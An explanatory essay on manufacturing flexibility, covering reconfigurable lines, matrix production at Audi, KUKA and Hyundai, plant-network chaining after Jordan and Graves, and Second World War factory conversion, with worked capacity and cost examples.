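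*Manufacturing Flexibility* (Harvard Business Review, 1993), a short report on Upton's research in 60 North American plants, concluded that computerization had made factories more rigid. But the plants may have been rigid before they were computerized. Owners may have put computers into plants that already made a few steady products, because software is easier to write for work that seldom changes. Upton's *What Really Makes Factories Flexible?* (Harvard Business Review, 1995) describes managers in one industry after another who wanted more flexibility and found it frustratingly hard to get.

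Computers could plausibly have made plants rigid, because control software of that period could handle only the situations its programmers had foreseen. An experienced paper maker who saw the sheet starting to tear could change the speed or tension, even on a product the plant had never made before. If this difference explains Upton's result, AI with similar judgement could reverse it, since it would add to a plant's experience as well as its automation. But if the computerized plants were rigid because their owners wanted long runs, better software would change little.

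### What AI could change

Programming is the obstacle that AI is most likely to reduce. Before a machining centre can make a new part, someone has to choose the cutters, plan their paths, set the speeds and check that nothing will collide. Suppose this takes 60 hours at $100 an hour, and the part also needs a $3,000 fixture and $1,000 of special cutters. Preparation then costs $10,000, or $100 a part for a run of 100. If AI cuts the programming cost to $300, preparation costs $43 a part, but $40 of that is for the fixture and cutters, which cheaper programming doesn't reduce.

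For a run of 10,000 parts, the same improvement saves 57 cents a part. Cheap programming therefore helps most with parts made in small numbers, such as those of large furnaces and presses. It also makes new designs quicker to introduce. But a faulty program can drive a cutter into the fixture, so a plant may still want a slow first run on the real machine. That run takes machine time however fast the AI writes the program.

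AI could also improve scheduling. Twenty jobs on one machine can run in about 2.4 billion billion different orders, and the best order can change when a cutter breaks or a casting arrives late. Any order that keeps the machines busy is good enough. But scheduling can't shorten the cutting itself, so if a machine cuts metal for 60% of the day, perfect scheduling can raise its output by at most two-thirds, and only if the machine spends the rest of the day waiting for work.

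The tool magazine limits the variety of parts a machine can make, and reprogramming cannot remove that limit. Suppose a magazine holds 60 cutters and each part needs 15. If the parts have no cutters in common, the magazine can hold the tools for only four of them. If designers standardize hole sizes and corner radii so that every part uses the same ten cutters plus five of its own, it can hold the tools for ten. AI could do much of this redesign. Cusumano describes an older version of the idea called group technology, in which companies classify parts by shape so that engineers can reuse designs and make similar parts together.

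Tool wear uses up space in the magazine as well. If a cutter lasts 30 minutes and the night's work needs four hours of cutting with it, the machine must start the night with eight copies, which take up more than an eighth of a 60-place magazine. Sensors and better software can help a machine use each cutter for longer, but hard metal will still wear it out. A robot could bring fresh cutters during the night, so the magazine would need fewer copies, although the base would still have to make the same number.

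Chips, the strips of metal cut from the workpiece, can wrap around a cutter or pile up under the next part so that it sits crooked. A person usually notices and clears them away, but a machine running alone may spoil a whole batch. AI could choose cuts that break the chips into short pieces, and a robot with good vision could clear them, so this obstacle may be mostly the cost of having someone watch the machine.

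Fixtures are harder to replace. A fixture has to hold the part still to within a few hundredths of a millimetre while the cutter pushes hard against it, which most robot hands can't do. A solid block fits in a standard vice, but a thin curved casting needs supports that match its shape. AI can design those supports and the system can machine them, but making them still takes metal and machine time. Designers can avoid some of these supports by adding flat faces for a vice to grip, but the faces make the part heavier unless an extra cut removes them.

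Part size is the strictest limit. A machining centre whose table travels one metre can't machine a three-metre press frame in one setup, however good its program. An industrial base that builds its own presses and furnaces therefore needs some very large machine tools, even if only a few of its parts require them. AI could keep these tools busier by pooling work from many factories, or it could redesign the frame as smaller pieces that bolt together. The joints would need their own machining and fasteners, and might make the press less stiff.

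## Reconfigurable lines and matrix production

Engineers have proposed two compromises between the dedicated line and the flexible manufacturing system. A reconfigurable manufacturing system is a line for one family of similar parts, and its owner can add or remove machines. Matrix production replaces the line with separate cells, and driverless vehicles carry each product between them along its own route.

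### A line for one family of parts

Yoram Koren, an engineer at the University of Michigan, proposed the reconfigurable system in 1995. In *Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems* (1999), Koren, Heisel and colleagues argued that transfer lines and flexible systems both wasted capital. One maker of car components used its transfer lines at only 53% of capacity on average, because some products were new or nearly obsolete and others never reached the forecast volume. Flexible systems wasted capital because their builders didn't know which parts a customer would make, so they included every function anyone might need.

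Designing a line for one part family limits the functions it needs. Cylinder heads for four-, six- and eight-cylinder engines differ in many details but have more features in common, so a line for all three needs only enough flexibility to cover the differences.

*Design of Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems* (Koren and Shpitalni, 2011) defines six characteristics of such systems and illustrates them with a line for engine parts. The line has three stages, with three, two and three computer-controlled machines. In each stage, an overhead carrier called a gantry loads and unloads the machines, and a longer gantry carries parts between stages.

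- Modularity means that the line consists of units that engineers can move or replace separately. Here each machine is a unit.
- Integrability means that units fit together quickly through standard mechanical and control connections. The gantries join the machines into stages and the stages into a line.
- Scalability means that the owner can add capacity in small amounts, by putting another machine in the slowest stage.
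- Convertibility means that engineers can switch the line to a new part, in this case by stopping and changing one machine at a time.
- Customization means that the flexibility stops at the part family. Koren and Shpitalni add machines that drill many holes in a particular part in a single stroke, as fast as a dedicated machine would.
- Diagnosability means that the line reveals the causes of its own defects. An inspection station measures parts during production, which shortens the period of poor output after each change.

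Customization is what should bring the line close to the speed of dedicated machinery. Most of the others make it cheaper to change.

### Adding capacity one machine at a time

Koren and Shpitalni also work through the design of a small system. A part needs 3.7 minutes of machining on one face and 8.5 on the other, and the plant has to make 500 parts in a working day of 1,000 minutes. That takes at least 500 × 12.2 / 1,000 = 6.1 machines, so the plant needs seven. Two machines on the first face finish a part every 1.85 minutes, and five on the second finish one every 1.7 minutes. The first stage is slower, so it limits the plant to 540 parts a day.

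Suppose demand then doubles over a year. If the plant can expand only by whole lines, it has to buy another seven machines at the start. With a reconfigurable line, it can add single machines to whichever stage is slower:

| Machines | On the first face | On the second face | Parts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 540 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 588 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 706 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 811 |
| 11 | 4 | 7 | 823 |
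| 12 | 4 | 8 | 941 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 1,059 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 1,081 |

If demand grows at a constant rate, the plant needs an average of about 10.5 machines over the year instead of 14, which is a quarter less capital. The saving shrinks as the plant grows, because each new line is a smaller fraction of total capacity. Two years later, when output grows from four lines' worth to eight, adding single machines saves only about 11%.

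The saving also has to cover the cost of the gantries, which make a reconfigurable system more expensive than separate lines of the same machines. If they added 15% to the price, the plant would still gain in the first year but lose slightly in the third. Scalability is therefore worth most for products that need only one or two lines.

Convertibility can reduce the output lost when the same seven machines switch to a new part. Suppose one crew takes a week to convert each machine. Stopping the line for the whole job would lose seven weeks of output. If the crew instead converts one machine at a time while the others run, and the converted machines can still make the old part, the line loses only about 1.6 weeks. More than half of that loss comes from the two weeks when the first face has only one machine. But seven crews working at once could convert a stopped line in one week, so a base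 with plenty of robots would gain little from converting machines one by one.

Shared stages also help when machines break down. If one machine fails in each of two separate three-machine lines, both lines stop. If gantries connect the lines at every stage, half the output continues as long as the failures are in different stages. However, a failed gantry stops the whole system. Koren and Shpitalni compare the two layouts, assuming that gantries work 96% of the time and machines 90%. With nine stages, the connected system produces more if each stage has four machines, but separate lines produce more if each stage has two.

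### Reconfigurable systems in use

*Reconfigurable manufacturing systems* (Koren, Gu and Guo, 2018) uses Ford's Windsor Engine Plant, built between 1998 and 2000, as its leading example. The plant has about 120 computer-controlled machines in 20 stages of six, and Ford has added capacity three times since 2000. This is good evidence that large plants can expand in steps, though it doesn't show what the steps cost.

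The plant's machines are general-purpose, and each uses one cutting tool at a time. According to the 2018 review, Windsor would gain customization if Ford replaced some of them with machines built for the part family. The best-known reconfigurable plant is therefore adaptable mainly because of its layout, and it lacks customization, the characteristic that was supposed to make such plants fast. In 2002, Koren's research centre exhibited a machine built for a part family, which could mill and drill engine blocks at five different angles and took less than two minutes to change from one angle to another.

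With six machines in each of 20 stages, a part can take any of 6²⁰ routes through Windsor, or about 3.7 million billion. Every machine has its own small errors, so parts that take different routes vary more than parts from a single line. A defect in a finished part is also hard to trace to the machine that caused it. The remedy is to inspect parts within the line, which adds to the capital cost. In 2006 General Motors installed an inspection machine from the same research centre at its engine plant in Flint, Michigan, to find surface pores less than a millimetre across without slowing the line.

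Koren and colleagues write that American car, aerospace and food companies now widely use the six characteristics. But *Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, a paper that classifies the elements behind convertibility and scalability, describes wide implementation in industry as still "rather limited". Both claims can be true if many companies have adopted some of the characteristics but few have adopted all six.

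### How matrix production works

On a conventional car assembly line, every car passes the same stations at the same pace. *Optimizing Flexibility and Commitments* (Bayraktar, Bodur and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix alternative, in which stations stand in a grid with no common pace and a driverless vehicle takes each product only to the stations it needs. Several stations may be able to do the same task, and the order of tasks can vary as long as each task comes after those it depends on.

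This freedom lets a plant absorb differences in the time each product takes. According to Computer & Automation's *Automotive production*, fitting the door seals to a coupé takes half as long as fitting them to a four-door saloon. Suppose the times are two and four minutes and half the cars are coupés. A strictly paced line has to allow four minutes for every car, so the seal station handles 15 an hour and stands idle for two minutes after each coupé. In a matrix, the station takes the next car as soon as it finishes the last one. It needs three minutes on average, so it can handle 20 an hour, a third more than on the line. If too many cars are waiting for seals, the central computer can send some of them to have their luggage compartments trimmed first.

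A third is the upper limit in this example, because manufacturers already recover part of the lost time on ordinary lines. They alternate cars that are quick to build with cars that are slow to build, so workers who fall behind on a saloon can catch up on the next coupé.

The matrix station can reach 20 cars an hour only if it never runs out of cars, so some have to wait. If cars arrive at random and the station is busy 90% of the time, standard queueing theory gives an average of 4.5 waiting cars. At 75% the average is only 1.25. Two stations at 90% would have nine cars waiting in separate queues, but about four in a shared queue. A plant with 100 stations and two $20,000 cars waiting for each would still tie up $4 million. In a base that doubles every year, that stock would cost about $2.8 million a year in lost growth. Better scheduling could reduce the stock, because cars in a real plant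 need not arrive at random.

The vehicles also need aisles, and they get in each other's way. *A traffic management system for large and heterogeneous vehicles* (2026) reports simulations in which adding vehicles raised throughput in every layout, but each layout had a fleet size beyond which congestion would dominate. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) shows that simple models of vehicle travel miss congestion in narrow aisles, so a simulated matrix plant can look faster than a real one would be. Small products cause less trouble, and Fraunhofer IPA's *Go with the flow* describes a "mini matrix" for highly automated assembly, in which shuttles carry the products at table height.

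Rearranging the grid takes preparation too. Opening a station can require new equipment, infrastructure and staff, and moving a task to another station can require training and test runs. Bayraktar and colleagues explain that manufacturers therefore usually make major changes between production years, often during a summer shutdown.

Their own model chooses the best dates for revising the layout plan while demand is uncertain. It cuts the expected cost of the stations in use by up to 28.65% compared with fixing every layout at the start, but by at most 4.99% compared with revising at every opportunity, so most of the gain comes from being able to revise the plan at all. These figures are calculated for car assembly, not measured in a plant, and they assume a discount for committing early.

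The best-known estimate of the benefit also comes from a model. In *Flexible assembly layouts in smart manufacturing*, Hottenrott, Schiffer and Grunow (2023) found that worker utilization and output could be up to 30% higher with a flexible layout than on an assembly line. Flexibility also improved the balance between keeping workers busy and holding few unfinished cars. The advantage was especially large while a company was introducing new kinds of drivetrain. *Flexible layouts for the mixed model assembly of heterogeneous vehicles* used a similar model and found that the benefit increases as the vehicles differ more.

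### Audi, KUKA and Hyundai

Audi originally hoped to assemble whole cars this way. Audi's *Modular assembly* describes how arculus, a start-up partly owned by Audi, began developing the system near the Ingolstadt plant in 2016. Audi expected productivity to rise by about 20%, and by more if the plant made many variants. It also expected to renew the stations affected by a model change while the others kept working, whereas an ordinary line would have to stop.

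The first application was much smaller, a test operation at Ingolstadt that fitted components to interior door panels before final assembly. In July 2022, Audi's *Modular Assembly* put the productivity gain at about 20%, while another Audi account of the project gives "up to 20 percent in some cases". Both figures are Audi's own, and door panels are far easier to move around a factory than car bodies.

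KUKA, a German robot maker, presented matrix production as a way to make robot cells interchangeable. KUKA (2016) claimed that a plant could add or remove cells, or divert work between them, without interrupting production. Hannover Messe's *KUKA launches a pilot plant for matrix production* announced a demonstration plant in Augsburg for March 2018, with standardized cells that contain robots, turntables and tool holders. According to KUKA (2018), the same system there made doors and wheel arches for different car makers. Each product still had its own tools, which the plant kept in a separate store. A demonstration plant can prove that matrix production is technically feasible, but it can't prove that the method is profitable.

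Hyundai went furthest, with a cell-based car factory in Singapore that opened in November 2023. 김's report in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, *컨베이어벨트 없는 현대차 공장… 로봇이 조립·검수·이동 ‘스마트 혁명’*, describes 27 cells, each able to build several models. Mobile robots bring the parts, and driverless vehicles carry the car bodies from one process to the next. According to Motorionline's *Hyundai ridisegna la produzione*, the plant can build up to 30,000 electric cars a year, and 200 robots do about half of the work.

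The plant's accounts suggest that it makes far fewer than 30,000 cars a year. Its revenue in 2025 was about 166 billion won, according to *현대차 싱가포르, 로보택시 타고 10% 성장…다크팩토리 전략도 본격화* (정, 2026) in Herald Business. Spread over 30,000 cars, that would be 5.5 million won each, or roughly $4,000. Unless the plant earns only a fee for assembly, it must have been running well below capacity.

The plant lost about 2.9 billion won in the first quarter of 2026, compared with more than 10 billion a year earlier. It supplied about 40 robotaxis in 2025 and some 30 more in early 2026, and has started making a Kia model. An industry source told the newspaper that the plant is closer to an experimental factory than an ordinary one. Its low output therefore doesn't mean cells are slow, but it also doesn't show whether they could match a line at full volume.

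Its record on new products is also hard to interpret. Roberts (2024) reports in *Hyundai launches Ioniq 6 production in Singapore* that the plant started making the Ioniq 5 in May 2023 and the Ioniq 6 about 14 months later. The two cars share a platform, and most components came from South Korea. Hyundai may have chosen the Ioniq 6 start date for commercial reasons, so the plant could have been ready earlier.

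Hyundai claims on its *manufacturing technology* page that its other plants, including a large one in Georgia in the United States, now use solutions proven in Singapore. However, the company still uses production lines. CNA's *Hyundai Motor opens US$2 billion EV factory in South Korea* describes a plant in Ulsan, completed in December 2026, that can make up to 200,000 cars a year. Autonomous carts carry parts there, and overhead robots move car bodies between lines, so that one body line can make several models. Hyundai seems to have combined flexible transport with production lines for high volume.

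### Comparison with dedicated and fully flexible systems

| System | Capital | Throughput | Introducing a new product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line | Low per part when full, but the owner has to buy a whole line at once | Highest for a single part | New tooling and often new machines, usually with a stoppage |
| Reconfigurable line | Extra cost for gantries and inspection, but the owner can add single machines | Between dedicated and flexible for the same investment, according to Koren and colleagues | One machine at a time, within the part family |
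| Matrix production | Extra cost for vehicles, aisles and waiting products | Up to 30% above an assembly line for varied cars, in a model | Changes to some stations while others run |
| Fully flexible system | High, because every machine has a wide range of functions | Lowest for the same investment, according to Koren and colleagues | New programs, cutters and fixtures |

The throughput figures have different baselines. Koren and colleagues compare their systems with a line that makes one part, while the matrix studies use a line that already builds different cars. If every product is identical, engineers can give each station on a line nearly the same amount of work, and the vehicles and queues of a matrix add cost without any benefit. The 30% advantage therefore doesn't apply to a factory that makes millions of identical gearboxes.

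Ranking reconfigurable systems above flexible ones also depends on predicting the part family correctly. A machine that drills many holes at once can stay useful through several generations of cylinder head, but not if designers replace the engine with an electric motor, which has no cylinder head. Windsor's general-purpose machines would be easier to move to other work. By leaving out the customized machines, Ford gave up some speed but kept equipment that could still be used if the part family changed.

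## Limited flexibility across a network of plants

A company with several plants can equip each one for just a few products, chosen so that production can shift between plants, instead of making every plant highly adaptable. Operations researchers use the term process flexibility for a plant's ability to make more than one of a firm's existing products. They draw it as a network, linking each plant to the products it has the tooling to make.

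### Three plants and three products

Suppose three plants can each make 100 units a year, and customers want 150 of product A, 100 of B and 50 of C. If each plant makes a different product, they sell 250 units in total. The plant making A can't meet demand, while the plant making C is idle half the time.

If every plant could make every product, the network would have nine links and sell all 300 units. In a chain, plant 1 makes A and B, plant 2 makes B and C, and plant 3 makes C and A. The chain also sells 300 units, but with only six links, because plant 3 makes its 50 units of C and spends the rest of the year on A.

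The chain also works when the plant with spare capacity can't make the product that needs it. If customers want 50 of A, 100 of B and 150 of C, the spare capacity is at plant 1, which can't make C. But plant 1 can take over half the production of B, which frees half of plant 2 for C.

The chain has a limit, because only two plants can make any one product. If customers wanted 250 units of A and 50 of B, the chain would sell 250 units in total, 50 fewer than a fully flexible network.

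### The General Motors study

In *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (1995), William Jordan of General Motors and Stephen Graves of MIT concluded that a little flexibility in the right places gives most of the benefit of total flexibility. The figures here are from the 1991 working-paper version.

Their main example has ten plants and ten products. Each plant can make 100 units, and average demand for each product is also 100. Demands are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40, cut off at 20 and 180. Demand for cars was about as uncertain. Car makers had to commit to tooling one to three years before production, and their sales forecasts at that stage were wrong by about 40% on average.

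| Network | Links | Expected sales | Share of the benefit of full flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product per plant | 10 | 853 | 0% |
| Five separate pairs | 20 | 896 | 43% |
| Chain with one link missing | 19 | 929 | 75% |
| Closed chain | 20 | 950 | 96% |
| Every product in every plant | 100 | 954 | 100% |

The pairs and the closed chain have the same number of links, and each plant makes two products. The pairs do much worse because one pair can't use the other's spare capacity. If customers want 130 units each of A and B but only 70 each of C and D, the plants that make A and B fall 60 units short while the plants that make C and D have 60 units of idle capacity. In a chain, a plant that makes both B and C can switch some of its time to B, and a neighbour that makes neither A nor B can help meet the extra demand by making up the missing C.

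Closing the chain adds 21 units, while the nine links before it add an average of about eight each. Without the last link, the product at one end of the chain can be made at only one plant, and the plant at the other end can make only one product. A surplus at one end can relieve a shortage at the other only by passing through every plant in between.

If output otherwise grows in proportion to capital, these figures suggest a value for each link. The ten extra links of the closed chain raise sales by 11%, so each is worth about 11% of a plant. The next 80 add only four units of sales in total, so they would be worth buying only if each cost less than 0.05% as much as a plant.

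Jordan and Graves also tested the idea on a case based on General Motors data, altered to protect company secrets. The case had 16 car models and eight plants of unequal size, and demand for similar models tended to rise and fall together. Full flexibility would have raised expected sales by 9.1% and required 110 new links. Six well-chosen links gave 94% of that gain, and a different set gave almost as much. Planners could therefore look among many good networks for one that was cheap to build.

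General Motors used chaining in its factories, according to Assembly Magazine. The trade publication SupplyChainBrain describes another company whose advisers estimated that it could get 80% of the benefit of full flexibility by having each plant make two product families. The advisers included David Simchi-Levi, one of the main theorists of chaining.

### Large networks and erratic demand

In *Understanding the Performance of the Long Chain and Sparse Designs*, Simchi-Levi and Wei (2012) note that little theory explained these results except for very large networks, and they set out to supply it. Their related paper, *Worst-case Analysis of Process Flexibility Designs*, compares the chain with other networks in which exactly two plants make each product. None of these networks has a better worst case than the chain if the uncertainty about demand is the same for every product.

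The chain captures a smaller share of the benefit of full flexibility as the network grows. In *Design for Process Flexibility*, Chou, Chua and colleagues (2010) simulated ten plants with normally distributed demand and a standard deviation of a third of the average. The chain captured about 94% of the benefit, but its share would be 70% in a network with an unlimited number of plants.

Eight neighbouring products in a chain can be made at only nine plants. Jordan and Graves's demand figures imply a roughly one-in-six chance that eight products together will need more than nine plants can make. A long chain contains many such groups, and idle plants farther along can't make up the shortfall because the connections at the edges of the group are already full.

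More erratic demand makes the problem worse. Chou and colleagues calculated these results for very large networks in which total capacity equals average demand:

| Demand for each product | Dedicated plants, share of full-flexibility sales | Chain, share of full-flexibility sales | Chain's share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation a third of the average | 87% | 96% | 70% |
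| Anything from zero to twice the average, equally likely | 75% | 90% | 58% |
| Either zero or twice the average | 50% | 75% | 50% |

The last row is easy to check. A plant in the chain is idle only if nobody wants either of its two products, which happens a quarter of the time.

Chains do better when capacity and demand are out of balance. If every plant has 15% more capacity than average demand, the chain's share in the normal case rises from 70% to 97%. If every plant has 15% too little, Chou and colleagues list a share of only 30%, but their formula counts demand that even a fully flexible network couldn't meet. Measured against full flexibility, the chain's share is about 95%, because nearly every plant has enough work. A capacity shortage is probably the more relevant case for a base that is growing as fast as it can build capital.

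A chain performs worst when all demand falls on one product and nobody knows in advance which one. In a network of 100 plants, all 100 could make that product under full flexibility, but only two could in a chain. A self-expanding base could face a milder version of this problem if it suddenly needed five times as many transformers.

*Optimality of Random Regular Graphs in Sparse Network Designs* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better layout for large networks. It uses the all-or-nothing demand in the table's last row. If a plant makes d products, the chance that there is no demand for any of them is 1/2^d. Limiting the loss to 1% in a large network therefore takes at least seven products per plant, however planners assign products to plants.

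Li and colleagues prove that a random network comes close to this minimum when the permitted loss is small, as long as every plant makes the same number of products and every product is made at the same number of plants. Halving the loss then requires each plant to make about one more product. In a chain where each plant makes a run of neighbouring products, halving the loss requires each plant to make about twice as many products as before. Scattered links work better because a group of products in short supply can draw on plants all over the network.

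A thousand plants with seven products each would have 7,000 plant-product links, compared with a million for full flexibility. The proof also covers products whose demands are unequal or rise and fall together, but it requires that no product's demand exceed a fixed multiple of a plant's capacity, so it doesn't cover the case where all demand falls on one product.

### Unequal plants and shutdowns

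The proof for random networks also assumes that all plants are the same size. A simple chain can perform poorly when plants differ in size, even in a small network. Suppose plant 1 can make 200 units and plants 2 and 3 can make 50 each, with average demands of 200 for A and 50 each for B and C. If customers want 280 of A and ten each of B and C, the chain sells only 270 units, because plants 1 and 3 can make at most 250 of A and plant 2 can't make A.

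Equipping plant 2 for A adds a seventh link and solves the problem. One of Jordan and Graves's guidelines, to connect each plant to roughly the same total expected demand, leads to the same choice. Plant 2's products have an expected demand of only 100, compared with 250 for each of the other plants.

Shutdowns pose a different risk. If one plant in a ten-plant chain closes, every product still has at least one plant. If two close, there is a 22% chance that they are neighbours in the chain, which leaves no plant able to make the product they share. A storm or power failure can easily stop two plants in the same region, so it is safer to put neighbours far apart.

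### Time lost to changeovers

Most of these models assume that a plant can make a second product without losing capacity, but real car plants lose time whenever they switch products. *Do Flexibility and Chaining Really Help?* (Choudhary, Hasija and Netessine, 2018) studies networks of car plants and accounts for this loss.

The INSEAD Knowledge article *A Potential Playbook for the Future of the Car Industry* reports that car makers reduced the flexibility of their plants between 1998 and 2006, although they were offering more models. Ford made nine models in flexible plants in 1998 and only three in 2006. The article also reports that some flexibility helped companies use their capacity, but that even a chain was too much because changeovers took so many hours of labour.

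Too little flexibility can also be expensive. The same article describes how Chrysler couldn't make enough PT Cruisers in 2000 while its minivans sold poorly. It built the two on dedicated lines and lost about $2 billion because it couldn't shift capacity quickly enough.

Whether a chain is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how long changeovers take. By a rough calculation, the chain in Jordan and Graves's ten-plant example would lose its advantage if making a second product took up about 14% of each plant's capacity. With the four-hour changeovers of the earlier stamping-press example, which took up 25% of the press's time, dedicated plants would sell more than the chain. With the ten-minute changeovers, which took up 1.4%, the chain would keep most of its advantage.

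The car makers' experience may also be a poor guide to automated factories, because the study measured the loss in hours of labour.

*Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Fatemi-Anaraki, Grunow and colleagues, 2026) models a plant's capacity as depending on how many products it makes, and demand as depending on where the plants are, since tariffs can raise the price of imports. In the paper's example, the best network could be more or less flexible than the one the usual model recommends. Choosing it improved the result by at most 3.2%, so the usual model was a reasonable guide there.

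### Known goods and new designs

A self-expanding base would often run short of products it can already make. It might need more motors one year and more bearings the next, as different parts of the base grew at different rates. A few extra links in each part of the network could deal with many of these shortages.

Sales figures would understate the value of flexibility to such a base, because its products are useful only in combination. Suppose the year's expansion plan needs 150 motors, 100 gearboxes and 50 control units, made as products A, B and C in the three-plant example. Dedicated plants make 250 of these 300 items, but only 100 motors, which is enough for two-thirds of the plan. The chain makes all 300, which raises the number of items by 20% and the amount of expansion by 50%.

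The plants don't need general-purpose machines to do this. Jordan and Graves point out that a chain can connect very different products through similar ones. One plant can make trucks and vans while another makes vans and cars, so no plant has to make both trucks and cars. A fairly specialized line with tooling for two similar products can therefore be part of a chain.

Links between existing plants are most useful for shortages that appear faster than anyone can build a factory. When a shortage develops more slowly, planners in a fast-growing base can equip the next new plants to make whatever is scarce.

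The models are much less helpful when designs change, because they assume a fixed list of products. A chain lets plants share work on products they are already tooled for, but it doesn't enable them to make a new design that no plant is tooled for. It can even make redesign more expensive, since a product made in two plants needs two new sets of tooling. Launching a product also disrupts the plant where it happens. Gopal, Goyal and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of New Product Introduction on Plant Productivity*, estimate that a launch reduced productivity at North American car plants by 12–15% on average, slightly more than the 11% that the chain added to sales in Jordan and Graves's example.

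## Converting existing factories: aircraft and tanks in the Second World War

A chain of flexible plants can shift production only among products that some plant already makes. In the Second World War, American and British manufacturers had to start making products that were new to them, quickly and in large numbers. Their success depended partly on convertibility, the extent to which an existing factory can be used to make a new product.

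People measured convertibility in two ways and often confused them. One measure is the share of the old factory that is usable for making the new product. The other is the share of the new product's needs that the old factory can supply. Suppose a car engine plant has 1,000 machine tools, of which 200 are suitable for making an aircraft engine, and the aircraft engine needs 2,000. Then 20% of the old plant is convertible, but it supplies only 10% of what the new product needs.

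### How much of the car industry could make aircraft

In December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war, the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that the car industry use its idle capacity to make 500 fighter planes a day. *The Strange Story of the Reuther Plan* (Clark, 1942) explains that the companies would keep their basic machines and fit them with new dies, jigs and fixtures. They would pool their equipment and skip the 1942 car models, which would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make the new tooling. Reuther, a toolmaker himself, thought the first planes could fly within six months.

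In a radio talk that month, Reuther (1940), in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*, said that the industry used only half of its capacity over a year and that the other half could make planes. The manufacturers answered that only 10 or 15% of their facilities were suitable for defence work. The estimates were still far apart a year later:

| Who | When | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
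| Car manufacturers | December 1940 | 10–15% | Facilities usable for defence work |
| Reuther | December 1940 | 50% | Capacity unused over a year |
| Alex Taub, a car engineer working for Britain | October 1941 | 50%, and up to 70% in some areas | Facilities usable for defence work |
| Reuther | Before December 1941 | 85% | Machinery that the companies could convert |
| Ford | When it set up aircraft-engine production | about 10% | Tools needed for the engine that Ford already had |

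Clark thought the percentages meant little, because nobody had said what the factories would make. Nearly all of the industry's machines could have made parts for army trucks, but machine guns would have been much harder to make. It was also unclear whether Reuther's 85% referred to machines or to the tools mounted on them. A milling machine can cut aircraft parts once it has a new fixture, so Reuther's 85% and Ford's 10% could both have been roughly right.

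The goal of 500 planes a day was certainly too high. It comes to 150,000 planes a year, assuming 300 working days. The country made just over 96,000 military aircraft in 1944, its best year, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces (AAF). Clark suspected that Reuther had chosen the number to attract attention, since Detroit lacked some of the machine tools and skills that aircraft required.

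Conversion was easier for simple products. *Converting Industry* (1942), a government broadcast, describes an orange-squeezer factory that switched to making gauges and a hair-curler factory that switched to making clamps for aircraft plants. The broadcast was meant to encourage other firms, so it featured successes.

### What manufacturers reused and what they built

The car companies did much of their early war work in new buildings. Ford built an aircraft-engine plant beside its older works at River Rouge and began a huge bomber plant at Willow Run, also in Michigan. Hudson built a plant for naval guns. Of the three largest companies, only General Motors did much conversion before the United States entered the war, and Clark says this involved a small part of its plant. The companies mainly contributed managers, engineers and toolmakers to the new factories.

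Toolmakers were especially valuable because every new product needed thousands of dies and fixtures. In peacetime, much of their work was for the next year's cars. When General Motors decided in 1941 to plan no new model, Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit* reported that the industry could offer another $35 million of tooling and 15 million hours of work, enough to occupy about 7,500 people for a year.

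Aircraft companies first increased production by enlarging their existing plants. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, records that none of the combat-aircraft plants authorized since June 1940 had produced a plane by December 1941, and none reached full production before 1943. The country relied on the enlarged plants through the first year of the war. Those plants had experienced managers and workers as well as equipment, so their success doesn't show that one kind of machinery was better than another.

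In August 1940 the War Department allowed manufacturers to start buying jigs, dies, tools, materials and other equipment before signing contracts. These purchases cost more than constructing the plants. Reusing an old building could save time, but the company still had to equip it.

Machine tools also mattered less for some parts of an aircraft than the argument over Reuther's plan implied. *Airframe Production*, a 1946 paper by the British aircraft executive Mensforth, estimates that machining took only 10–14% of the hours spent on an airframe, which is the aircraft without its engines, propellers and instruments. Workers spent most of the rest forming sheet metal, riveting it together and installing equipment. Even if every machine tool in Detroit had been convertible, those tools could not have done most of the work on an airframe.

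An aircraft engine, by contrast, consists largely of machined metal. Both governments brought in car makers mainly to build engines, and over three-quarters of the British motor industry's aircraft workers made them. Most of the machines that British firms used on airframes were general-purpose, while engine and propeller makers used many more single-purpose machines.

### One tank with several engines

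Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, argued that tanks were so different from cars that they needed different plants, and that no tank plant existed when rearmament began. Chrysler therefore built a new tank arsenal for the government. Companies with experience making engines could still supply them, and this affected the tank's design.

In March 1942 Reuther debated the matter with C. E. Wilson, the president of General Motors. In excerpts that the union later published, Reuther complains that three companies were preparing to build the M4 tank with different engines. Chrysler was combining several car engines into one unit, General Motors was using a pair of diesels, and Ford had a V-8 derived from an aircraft engine. Reuther wanted Ford's engine in every tank. That would have avoided designing three sets of tooling, simplified repairs, and freed the other companies' equipment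 for other work.

When Wilson asked which engine should be the standard, Reuther answered that the best one would be fine if the country could get enough of it, but that for the moment it had to take one available in sufficient quantity for every tank. He thought Ford could supply such an engine. Wilson pointed out that Ford's engine was new and asked what the army should put in its tanks in the meantime. By December the army said it had decided on a standard engine. Using each company's existing designs and equipment can bring production forward, but it leaves users with several incompatible products to maintain. A self-expanding base would then have to make and store more kinds of spare parts.

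### Willow Run

At Willow Run, Ford set out to use methods it had developed for cars to build the B-24, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. The first plan was to make 100 kits of parts a month for other companies to assemble. In 1941 the government raised this to 150 kits and 200 complete bombers a month, and Ford tripled the planned size of the plant.

Ford's most disputed decision was to form aluminium parts with hard steel dies. Many in the industry preferred dies of softer metal, which they thought were gentler on aluminium. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* describes the steel dies as more precise, longer-lasting and perfectly safe for the parts.

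The break-even calculation for a dedicated line also applies to dies. Suppose a steel die costs $2,000 and lasts indefinitely, while a soft one costs $400 and wears out after 1,000 parts. The steel die breaks even at 5,000 parts. If engineers change the part after 2,000, the plant has spent $2,000 on the steel die when two soft dies would have cost $800.

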